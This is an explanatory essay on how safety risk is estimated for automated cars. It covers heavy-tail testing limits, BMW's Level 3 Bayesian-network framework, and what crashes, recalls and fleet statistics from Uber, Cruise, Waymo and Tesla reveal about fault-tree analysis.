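If a service enters a new city and its recordings contain no trams or snow, weighting the data cannot show how often either occurs there. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, warns that every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. The local peculiarities he has collected include chairs that reserve parking spaces and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term.

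### The heavy tail

Koopman also argues that there may be too many different rare events for testing to find them all. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two situations in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. In each, the developers test for a billion miles and fix whatever they find.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
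| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds that appear in the test | Practically all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more than before, with luck | 1.01 million |

If there are many kinds of triggering conditions, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes achieve almost nothing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that finding enough of the unknown hazards might then be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

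The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish which of the two situations real roads resemble, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The developers would see about 1,000 surprises in either case, but the Good–Turing count, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once, would differ. It would be practically zero with 100 kinds and about 990 with 100,000. A count of 990 predicts a new kind of surprise every 1.01 million miles, the same as Koopman's figure. A company that sorts its surprises into kinds can therefore use this count to check how heavy its own tail is.

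The example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 families of 100, and that fixing one member fixes the whole family. The test would then reveal 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his position paper, that generalising from observed events to classes of unusual situations will help.

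Koopman has since become more pessimistic. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that they can't catch every edge case, and that retraining sometimes fails to fix even a known one. Many edge cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things, such as a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole.

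He defines an edge case as a condition that is rare in the training data, whether or not it is rare on the road. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. Driving data would soon reveal this weakness, because vehicles often encounter people dressed this way. The heavy tail consists of conditions that are rare both in the training data and on the road.

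Koopman asks only that developers catch enough problems for people to accept the remaining risk. In his view, the industry's practical answer is the remote assistant, a person the car contacts when its confidence is low. This can work for a blocked lane or an ambiguous traffic light if the car requests help in time and the assistant understands the scene. But Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases, so the car may never request help.

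## How BMW assessed its Level 3 system

BMW had to answer these questions about exposure, error rates and shared causes before it could sell the Personal Pilot L3, which drove the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023), customers in Germany could order it as an option, and it worked in the dark. BMWBlog reports that it did not work in rain, in roadworks or below 3 °C.

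Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework that they say "underpinned" the system's development, release and regulatory approval. Moritz Werling works for BMW, and his co-authors come from the consultancies exida and Eracons and from the Technical University of Munich, so this is largely BMW's own account. They chose the examples to explain the method and warn that the numbers are less realistic as a result. The paper shows how BMW reasoned, but its figures are not evidence of how safe the car was.

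### From human injuries to a target

The acceptance criterion is a positive risk balance, which means that switching the system on must reduce the average risk of injury. Werling and colleagues compare the system with human drivers at three levels of injury. In their example, accident statistics show 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving.

| Injury level | Cases in 10⁹ hours | Human rate per hour |
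|---|---|---|
| Slight or worse | 900 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe or worse | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fatal | 10 | 10⁻⁸ |

The system must stay below all three rates by an extra safety factor. Crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent don't count against it.

The human rates have to come from the kind of driving the system will do. If fewer people die per hour in traffic jams than on motorways in general, a rate for all motorway driving would be too lenient for a traffic-jam system. Werling and colleagues note that, for this reason, restricting a system to safer conditions can make its criterion stricter.

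Next, the engineers list combinations of a traffic scenario and a dangerous reaction by the car, without yet asking what might cause the reaction. For a short event such as a vehicle cutting in, they calculate the risk as

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × P(dangerous reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

The team first assumes that the car always reacts wrongly, and accepts the risk if it is still negligible. For example, a tree is estimated to fall between the car and the vehicle ahead 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, with a 10% chance of severe injury. This contributes 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, or 0.4% of the human rate. If the risk is too high, the team can change the product or write a safety requirement. In another example, automatic lane changes would require a failure rate that looks unrealistic for the planned sensors, so the team drops the function.

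The paper's main example needs a requirement. A vehicle has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the automated car's path. The vehicle ahead steers around it, and the automated car will hit it unless it brakes. The team works out how often the car may fail to react:

- encounters, from fleet data: one in 50 hours, or 0.02 per hour
- probability of a collision if the car doesn't react: 1
- probability of a death in such a collision: 0.1
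- deaths if the car never reacts: 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻³ per hour
- permitted deaths in this scenario: 10⁻⁹ per hour
- permitted probability of failure: 10⁻⁹ / (2 × 10⁻³) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter

The budget of 10⁻⁹ is a tenth of the human fatality rate in the example. It is provisional, and the team can later move some of it from one scenario to another.

Under ISO 26262, the same hazard receives only ASIL B because the scenario is rare enough for exposure class E2. Werling and colleagues apply the ASIL to the development process and use the 5 × 10⁻⁷ figure as the target for the system's performance.

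### Three channels and a vote

A single sensor channel would need about 2 million encounters without a miss to support that target, so the example uses a camera, a lidar and a radar channel. Each channel tracks objects with a neural network and requests emergency braking if an object in the car's lane is closer than the distance the car needs to stop safely. The car brakes if at least two channels request it.

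If the three channels are equally good and fail independently, each can miss at most about one vehicle in 2,450 for the vote to meet its target. In the paper's example, the vote fails with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times the target, even if the channels share no cause of failure.

A "comfort channel", separate from the emergency channels, drives the car. The vote matters only if the comfort channel fails to react sufficiently. The team can therefore keep the safety checks simple and leave smooth driving to more complicated software.

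BMW's actual design was slightly more complex. Its comfort channel combined data from all the sensors and respected safety limits. Each sensor channel calculated its own limit on what the car could safely do, and the car switched to a safe fallback path if it violated two or more of these limits.

### Detection distance instead of pass or fail

In a fault tree, each channel either detects the blocking vehicle in time or misses it. Werling and colleagues instead record the distance at which the channel first locates the vehicle accurately enough. They treat this distance as a random variable because a late detection can still prevent a crash or make it less severe.

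This example uses their formulas to illustrate the difference, with invented distances and no braking errors. The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It covers 7.5 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, so it has to start reacting at least 23.6 metres before the obstacle.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection distance | 30 m | 20 m | 12 m |
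| Distance at which the channel requests braking | 23.6 m | 20 m | 12 m |

The vote succeeds when the second channel makes its request, so the car reacts at the middle distance, 20 metres. After the delay it has 12.5 metres left:

collision speed = √(15² − 2 × 7 × 12.5) ≈ 7.1 m/s

The car hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h, with less than a quarter of its original kinetic energy. A fault tree with a limit of 23.6 metres would count the lidar and radar as failed. The vote would then fail too, and the analyst would have to assume a collision at 54 km/h.

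A channel can also miss the vehicle altogether. Werling and colleagues estimate this probability separately, because a distribution fitted to successful detections gives no reliable information about misses.

### From tree to Bayesian network

The three detection distances depend on the same circumstances, such as the car's speed and the angle of the blocking vehicle. Werling and colleagues represent these dependencies in a Bayesian network and estimate its parts from different sources.

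In the example, BMW's customer fleet supplies the car's speed and the position and type of the blocking vehicle, which is a car in 72% of cases and a truck in 28%. The fleet can't measure the blocking vehicle's mass, so the team takes typical masses for cars and trucks from other sources. A copula preserves the relations between the quantities the fleet measures. For instance, vehicles with a larger sideways offset tend to project further into the lane.

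The team takes detection distances from test-track runs, fits a formula that predicts them from speed, angle and offset, and adds random variation for what the formula can't explain. The network then calculates the collision speed and, from the two vehicles' masses, how abruptly each one changes speed. The team uses published accident research to convert this into a probability of injury.

A network can capture combinations that a tree with average values would miss. For example, long trucks can be hard to track and also dangerous to hit. If a 2.5-tonne car runs into a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 40 km/h and the two move on together, the first car's speed drops by 15 km/h. If it hits a stationary 20-tonne truck instead, its speed drops by almost 36 km/h. The most severe collisions could therefore be those in which the sensors react late, and multiplying an average miss rate by an average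 injury rate would then understate the risk.

However, the team can include only the links it knows about. In the example, the formula for one sensor explains only about 48% of the variation in its detection distance (measured on a logarithmic scale), and the model treats the rest as independent noise. If an unlisted condition shortens the detection distance of all three channels, the simulation will treat their late detections as unrelated. The team can look for this by checking whether the unexplained errors of different channels rise and fall together, and can model the relation with another copula. That helps with ordinary late detections, but complete misses are too rare to check this way. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence between rare failures is difficult to estimate.

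The beta-factor model, a simple alternative they mention for such failures, assumes that a fixed share β of each channel's failures affects all channels at once. If each channel misses one vehicle in 1,000 and β is 1%, the shared misses alone have a probability of 10⁻⁵, twenty times the target. To meet the target, at most one in 2,000 of each channel's misses could be shared. Whichever diagram the team draws, it can't determine whether the share is that small from a thousand test runs with one or two misses.

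### The first result and the remedy

To calculate the risk, the team simulates 100,000 encounters. For each one, it draws a random value for every quantity in the network, in order from the causes through detection and braking to injury. The average probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying by 0.02 encounters per hour gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. This scenario therefore produces about seven times as many severe injuries as human drivers cause in all scenarios combined.

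Most of these injuries presumably result from late detections, because complete misses by two channels have a probability of only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and can account for at most about a fifth of the total. A fault tree with the basic event "the channel never detects the vehicle" would therefore have left out most of the injuries.

The confidence interval covers only the randomness of the simulation, not errors in the network or its data. It may also be unreliable for the rarest events. Among 100,000 encounters, the team can expect about one in which two channels miss the vehicle completely, with a one in three chance of none. Werling and colleagues say the simplified model can easily process millions of encounters. They also compare some of its results with the behaviour of the real vehicle. Simulations with the actual driving software take much longer and need special methods for rare events.

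The team then uses sensitivity analysis to find which quantities contribute most to the risk. In the example, the car's speed contributes most, because at higher speeds the sensors detect the obstacle at shorter distances and the car needs more room to stop. More accurate brake control would hardly reduce the risk.

In the fleet data, vehicles end up between the lanes because traffic in the neighbouring lane is congested, so the team limits how much faster the automated car may drive than that traffic. Werling and colleagues say that they choose this limit so that the risk stays within the budget, but they give neither the limit nor the new risk. The channels could also report an object sooner if they required fewer consistent measurements, but the car would then brake more often for objects that aren't there. A lower speed limit for the whole system is another option, but it would make the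 system available much less often.

The remedy leaves the detectors unchanged, and analysing a tree of sensor failures probably would not have led to it. Minimal cut sets show which failures have to coincide, but not how a small change in speed would affect the severity of the crash.

The team repeats this process for each scenario until the total risk meets the criterion. Werling and colleagues report that the estimated risk usually falls with each round but sometimes rises when real data replace an early assumption.

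### What remains of the fault tree

Werling and colleagues recommend fault trees and event trees for the early stages, when a team has little data and relies on assumptions from earlier projects. The trees give a first indication of the risk and of how much data the team will need. They consider the trees insufficient for the final assessment, mainly because the variables are binary. They add that common causes and other links that emerge during development can be hard to represent in trees.

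The first objection is convincing for the blocked lane, where collision speed matters as much as detection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima showed that an analyst can keep the tree by deriving a threshold from the physics of braking, but a threshold still weights minor and severe collisions equally. The second objection is weaker because an analyst can add a common cause to a tree as a separate event, as Kramer and colleagues did with fog and light. When three sensors and the brakes all depend on several continuous quantities, however, this becomes cumbersome and a network is easier to use.

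Much of the tree's logic survives in the network.

| Fault tree | Network |
|---|---|
| "The channel misses the vehicle" | Distribution of detection distances, plus the probability of a complete miss |
| Two-out-of-three gate | Middle of the three distances |
| Condition on an inhibit gate | Factor such as speed or angle, with its own distribution |
| OR gate for an injury in either vehicle | The same formula, P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) |
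| Ranking of minimal cut sets | Sensitivity analysis |

Engineers can also still calculate the target from the top down. Werling and colleagues point out that engineers can easily convert a fault tree into a network and can often represent parts of the network as fault trees with exact solutions.

The team analyzes random hardware faults separately, using a conventional fault tree or a Markov model, and compares the results with the limits in ISO 26262. For software faults, it relies on rigorous development. The simulated risk therefore covers only performance, and the framework doesn't combine all causes of a collision under one top event. The omitted risk may be small, because the car monitors its components and stops if one fails. But the hardware limit for a single ASIL D safety goal, 10 FIT, equals the entire human fatality rate in the example. The two figures aren't equivalent, because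 most hardware faults would not kill anyone, but a company claiming a positive risk balance should show how much risk these faults add.

### No credit for imperfect channels

ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a strict requirement among several elements and develop each one less rigorously. For example, two ASIL B elements can together fulfil an ASIL D requirement. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself.

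Werling and colleagues object to the last condition. In their example, the car must avoid a collision with the blocking vehicle. Each of the three sensor channels sometimes misses the vehicle, so none meets this requirement alone, and the team has to develop all three at the original level. The standard does not take into account that the vote stops a fault in one channel from determining how the car reacts.

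The standard is cautious because losing one channel can make the vote much more likely to fail. Suppose each channel independently misses one vehicle in 1,000. While all three work, the vote fails in about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters. If a software fault disables one channel, the vote fails whenever either of the others misses the vehicle, which happens in about 2 × 10⁻³ of encounters. The system still works most of the time, but it is roughly 670 times more likely to fail because the remaining channels sometimes miss vehicles.

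The effect depends on how often such faults occur. If they are allowed to add at most 10⁻⁷ to the probability of failure, one of the channels can be silent in at most one encounter in 20,000. Werling and colleagues propose that a revised standard permit such calculations. That would be more sensible than a rule that treats a channel with a small error rate as if it offered no protection. But engineers have no accepted way to measure the probability of a software fault, so the industry would first have to agree on assumptions.

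Werling and colleagues also criticise how ISO 26262 sets its levels. The standard has no explicit limit on acceptable risk, although its tables imply one. That limit is the same for every product and hazard, while a positive risk balance depends on how safely people drive in the same conditions and on the sum of all hazards. ASILs also tend to rise with a system's hours of use, although these don't affect a per-hour comparison. The researchers would prefer a table that links each ASIL to a failure probability, as IEC 61508 does for its own levels, and a separate acceptance criterion.

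### Monitoring after release

Werling and colleagues concede that a team may overlook a hazardous scenario, and that traffic may change after release, possibly because of automated cars themselves. The UN regulation for such systems therefore requires manufacturers to monitor them. In the paper's example, a team working around the clock examines every case in which a car stopped because the driver didn't take over or because the system could not continue safely. If such stops cluster on one stretch of road, BMW can switch the function off there.

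Fleet data can quickly check some of the assumptions. At 0.02 encounters per hour, 10,000 hours of driving should contain about 200 blocked lanes, enough to reveal a large error in that rate. Fatality rates take far longer to confirm. Emergency stops are a poor indicator of misdetections, because a car doesn't stop for an obstacle it hasn't detected. Werling and colleagues say that the Personal Pilot L3 was operating within the expected norms, but give no figures.

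### Outside assessments and the end of both products

Outsiders don't seem to have published an assessment of the framework. The closest is *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, in which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) review ways to reduce road testing. They work at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car parts supplier Continental, which funded the research. They found gaps or other serious shortcomings in every approach they examined, and none that could fully replace road tests. BMW's framework uses road data as well as simulation, so the review doesn't refute it, but the findings are a reason to want more detail on how well the simulated risk matched the risk on the road.

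*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes that authorities use the same basic calculation as BMW. They would estimate risk by multiplying the exposure to each scenario by the probability and severity of a crash, then adding up all scenarios. Two months after the BMW paper, ISO published ISO/TS 5083, a specification for Level 3 and 4 systems, which Britain's standards body, BSI, lists as *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025). According to BSI, it gives guidance on design, testing and monitoring after release, but exempts systems already in operation or under development. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft suggesting that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. They warn that the usual calculation for Level 2 would give an infeasible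 test distance at higher levels.

Mercedes-Benz sold the only other Level 3 system in Germany, Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. The company does not appear to have published a comparable account of its safety calculations. Fraunhofer IKS's conference programme, *Safetronic 2025*, lists a talk by Maximilian Klumpp of Mercedes-Benz on quantitative risk criteria for an automated driving system. The talk's title suggests a starting point similar to BMW's, but doesn't show whether Mercedes-Benz used fault trees, Bayesian networks or another method.

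Both companies withdrew their systems in 2026. In January, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes-Benz had dropped Drive Pilot for the time being. It is working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, according to WardsAuto. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that BMW planned to discontinue the Personal Pilot L3 when it updated the 7 Series in April. The reported reasons were commercial. The option cost €6,000, needed an expensive lidar and worked only in slow motorway traffic. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026).

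BMW's replacement is a Level 2 system that steers at up to 130 km/h while the driver watches the road, so a fault tree for a missed obstacle again includes the driver as a backup. Because of the change, the fleet of Level 3 cars that could have been used to test BMW's risk estimate will stop growing.

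## What crashes, recalls and fleet data show about the trees

Few Level 3 cars are on the road, so most evidence of how automated driving fails in traffic comes from American robotaxis and Tesla's driver assistance. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and file a public report for each recall. These documents contain no fault trees, but they often describe what the car detected and what it did next, which is usually enough to place the failure on a branch of a tree.

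### A pedestrian detected 5.6 seconds before impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
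|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected her, about 110 metres away. At its maximum automatic braking of 7 m/s², it needed about 28 metres to stop.

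Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it never detected that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. The developers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software did predict a collision, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

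By then, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and it was designed to slow down gradually in that case. If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39.

The small fault tree with invented numbers has no branch for this crash, because both the radar and the lidar detected her. A tree with separate branches for errors in class, state and planning, like the one for valet parking, would include it. But several of the causes were design decisions that applied on every trip, so their probability in a tree is 1 and they don't reduce the probability of a cut set that contains them.

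The operator, who was supposed to be the backup, spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. If that share were typical and unrelated to the hazards, an AND gate for the driver would reduce the risk by a factor of about three, compared with the factor of 100 assumed in the earlier example. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while driving the car, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

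In the October 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, a human driver struck a woman and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The robotaxi had misjudged the collision. A fault tree for "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" ends at the first impact, so it cannot include the dragging. The dragging needs a tree with a different top event, "the car moves while a person is underneath it", and branches for recognising the contact, locating the person and deciding to stay put.

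### Floodwater and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. This looks like a planning or specification error, since the car should have stopped. But a perception error may also have contributed, because the car could have detected the water and still misjudged its depth. The filing does not give the software's depth estimate.

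The area had two flash flood warnings that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo immediately restricted the operational design domain to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, and began working on a permanent remedy. In a fault tree, this restriction replaces the event "the car drives into a flood" with "the restrictions fail to keep the car away from one". The new event can still happen too often. In May, Waymo suspended service in six cities after two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

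In another recall, it is hard to tell from the public record which branch of the tree applies. Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first cause belongs to planning and the second to perception. The remedy addresses both, so it doesn't show which applied.

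The 13 events in the filing happened on three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same roadworks, so for estimating a rate, these events are closer to three independent observations than to 13.

### School buses and a remedy that may have failed

Every US state requires traffic to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus while students were getting off. Waymo then found that its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus but drove on too early.

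According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars had long been designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and should move, even if it had detected the stop arm. The minimal cut set consists of a reasonable rule against blocking priority vehicles and a wrong prediction, and a team that examined only one of them would have had little reason to expect a failure.

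The branch may have remained open after Waymo finished updating 3,067 cars on 17 November 2025. The Austin school district reported that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The NTSB is investigating further incidents there in January 2026.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo cars, and most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to the Reuters report *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

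The timing of the incidents alone does not show that the update achieved little. Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA, and more than 4 million by the following spring, according to EVwire. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles, before the update was complete. If the cars have since driven 160 million miles during school terms, half of the incidents could have come after the update even if the rate per mile had fallen by almost 90%.

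Even so, fixing a known cause should have left almost no such events. The update may have removed only part of the prediction problem, or the first analysis may have overlooked another route to the same top event, such as a failure to recognise the stop arm. NHTSA has not yet established the causes.

An analyst should therefore not set a branch to zero just because developers have found a cause and changed the software. The branch needs a new upper limit based on encounters since the change, as with any new software version. The top event also needs a branch for unidentified causes, and a violation after the fix is evidence that this branch matters.

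### Glare, dust and an inattentive driver

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns failures much closer to the original example of a low sun. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and includes glare and airborne dust among the conditions of concern. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

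The event "object missed" describes these crashes fairly well, but the alleged defect is in the warning system, which in Zeller's component trees would be a measure attached to the detector. Multiplying the detector's error rate by the failure rates of the warning and the driver would be a mistake, because glare can affect all three when the warning system depends on the same cameras and the driver may be looking into the same sun.

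Suppose that, in glare, the detector misses 2% of vehicles, the warning fails 10% of the time and the driver fails to react 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, 2 in 100,000 encounters end in a crash. If the warning always fails when the detector does, and an unwarned driver fails to react 10% of the time, the crash rate is 2 in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, the delay before each alert, and the conditions the system can't recognise. It also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The answers could help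 an analyst estimate the conditional error rates for an inhibit gate. The investigation still appeared to be open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

Crash reports are a poor source for the driver's failure rate because they leave out the crashes that drivers prevented. NHTSA is investigating 16 crashes of Avride robotaxis that had safety monitors on board. Only one report mentions a monitor trying to intervene, according to Jones in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, but this doesn't mean that monitors fail 15 times out of 16.

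### Where the errors lay

| Case | Main error in the public record | Foreseeable condition? | Does "object missed" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Classification, prediction and a rule that delayed braking | Yes, people cross away from crosswalks | No |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Misjudged collision | Yes, though rare | Not for the dragging |
| Waymo, flood | Response to water, possibly also its estimated depth | Yes | No |
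| Waymo, construction zones | Planning, perception or both | Yes, some closures were planned | Possibly |
| Waymo, school buses | Prediction and a rule about blocking buses, with later causes unknown | Yes | Not for the recalled behaviour |
| Tesla, reduced visibility | Lost or undetected vehicle, late or missing warning | Yes | Largely |

Only the Tesla crashes clearly fit a fault tree whose basic events are missed objects. A tree could include the other errors, but the analyst would need basic events such as "detected water does not lead to a stop", which depend on the specification as much as on the detector. The triggering conditions, such as floods and school buses, were all ordinary, and it was harder to anticipate how the software would respond to them than to name them.

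Recalls probably overstate the share of planning errors, because a recall usually requires a defect that someone can describe and repair. A network that misses one pedestrian in a million for no obvious reason might never lead to a recall.

Some crashes don't fit neatly into either category. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) has opened an investigation. No camera could have detected the child through the SUV. The relevant question may be whether the car was driving slowly enough for a street where children were likely to appear.

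### Crash rates across the fleet

Waymo has driven enough miles for researchers to count some top events directly. The most recent comparison with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

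Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Collisions of this type that caused an injury fell by 96% (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment fell by 91% (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly, and none of the 11 crash types became significantly more common.

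*Rise of the machines*, an independent 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. The study covered 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, according to CBT News. According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for humans, partly because of the small sample.

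Crash types can also help show whether a detector causes unnecessary braking, because a car that often brakes for objects that aren't there should be rear-ended more often. In the same study, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. Being rear-ended therefore accounts for nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' (0.60 / 0.32 ≈ 1.9), even though it happens less often per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes in this way, but an analyst who looked only at the mix could wrongly conclude that unnecessary braking had increased the risk of being rear-ended.

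Counts of the most serious crashes are small. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles, a difference of 45 crashes, according to EVwire. This implies about three such crashes where the benchmark predicted 48. Given random variation in a count of three, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%, before allowing for errors in the benchmark.

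### What the tree still adds

For estimating how often Waymo's cars injure people in Phoenix, a crash count is better evidence than a fault tree. It includes the effects of common causes, unknown triggering conditions and planning errors, even if nobody has listed them. At an average of 15 mph, 220 million miles take about 15 million hours. If an outcome never occurred in that time, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about 200 FIT, which is 200 times BMW's example budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour (1 FIT) in one scenario.

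Fatal crashes are still too rare to support a confident estimate of a robotaxi fleet's death rate. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. An equally dangerous robotaxi fleet would have a 9% chance of causing none over that distance. A fault tree can combine more frequent events, such as late detections and hard braking, with estimates of crash severity, but its result is useful only if it links those events correctly.

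A new city is a different problem because the conditions change. Waymo leaves Atlanta out of its comparisons by city because it has driven too few miles there for a statistically significant result. Insurers can use credibility weighting, which averages a new city's claims rate with the rate from established ones and gives the new city more weight as its data grow. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to automated cars. Engineers can use a fault tree to identify which risks will change, which they can't do with the average alone. If a fleet moved from a dry city to one with frequent flash floods, for example, they could update the exposure to flooded roads and examine that branch before the first storm.

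New software causes a similar problem, because a total over 220 million miles mixes many versions. If a faulty release doubled the rate of injury crashes for nine weeks at 2 million miles a week, those 18 million miles would raise the overall average by only 8%. Analysts can look at each release separately, but then they have far fewer crashes to count. A fault tree can show which other functions use a component that developers have changed. In the school-bus case, developers could have used one to trace the new prediction method to the rule about blocking buses, provided someone had drawn that connection in the tree.

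Crash totals also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. Waymo has a good crash record, but its vehicles also committed the school-bus violations addressed by the recall. Waymo reported no collisions from these violations, so they would not appear in an injury rate.

### Gaps in the public record

Fleet data could test a tree's lower-level events as well as its top event. A manufacturer could check how often one sensor misses an object, two sensors miss it together, or a warning comes too late, and compare those frequencies with the tree's predictions. Outsiders can't do this with the published reports, which give the number of incidents but usually not how many buses, flooded roads or glare episodes the cars handled correctly. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a conditional error rate.

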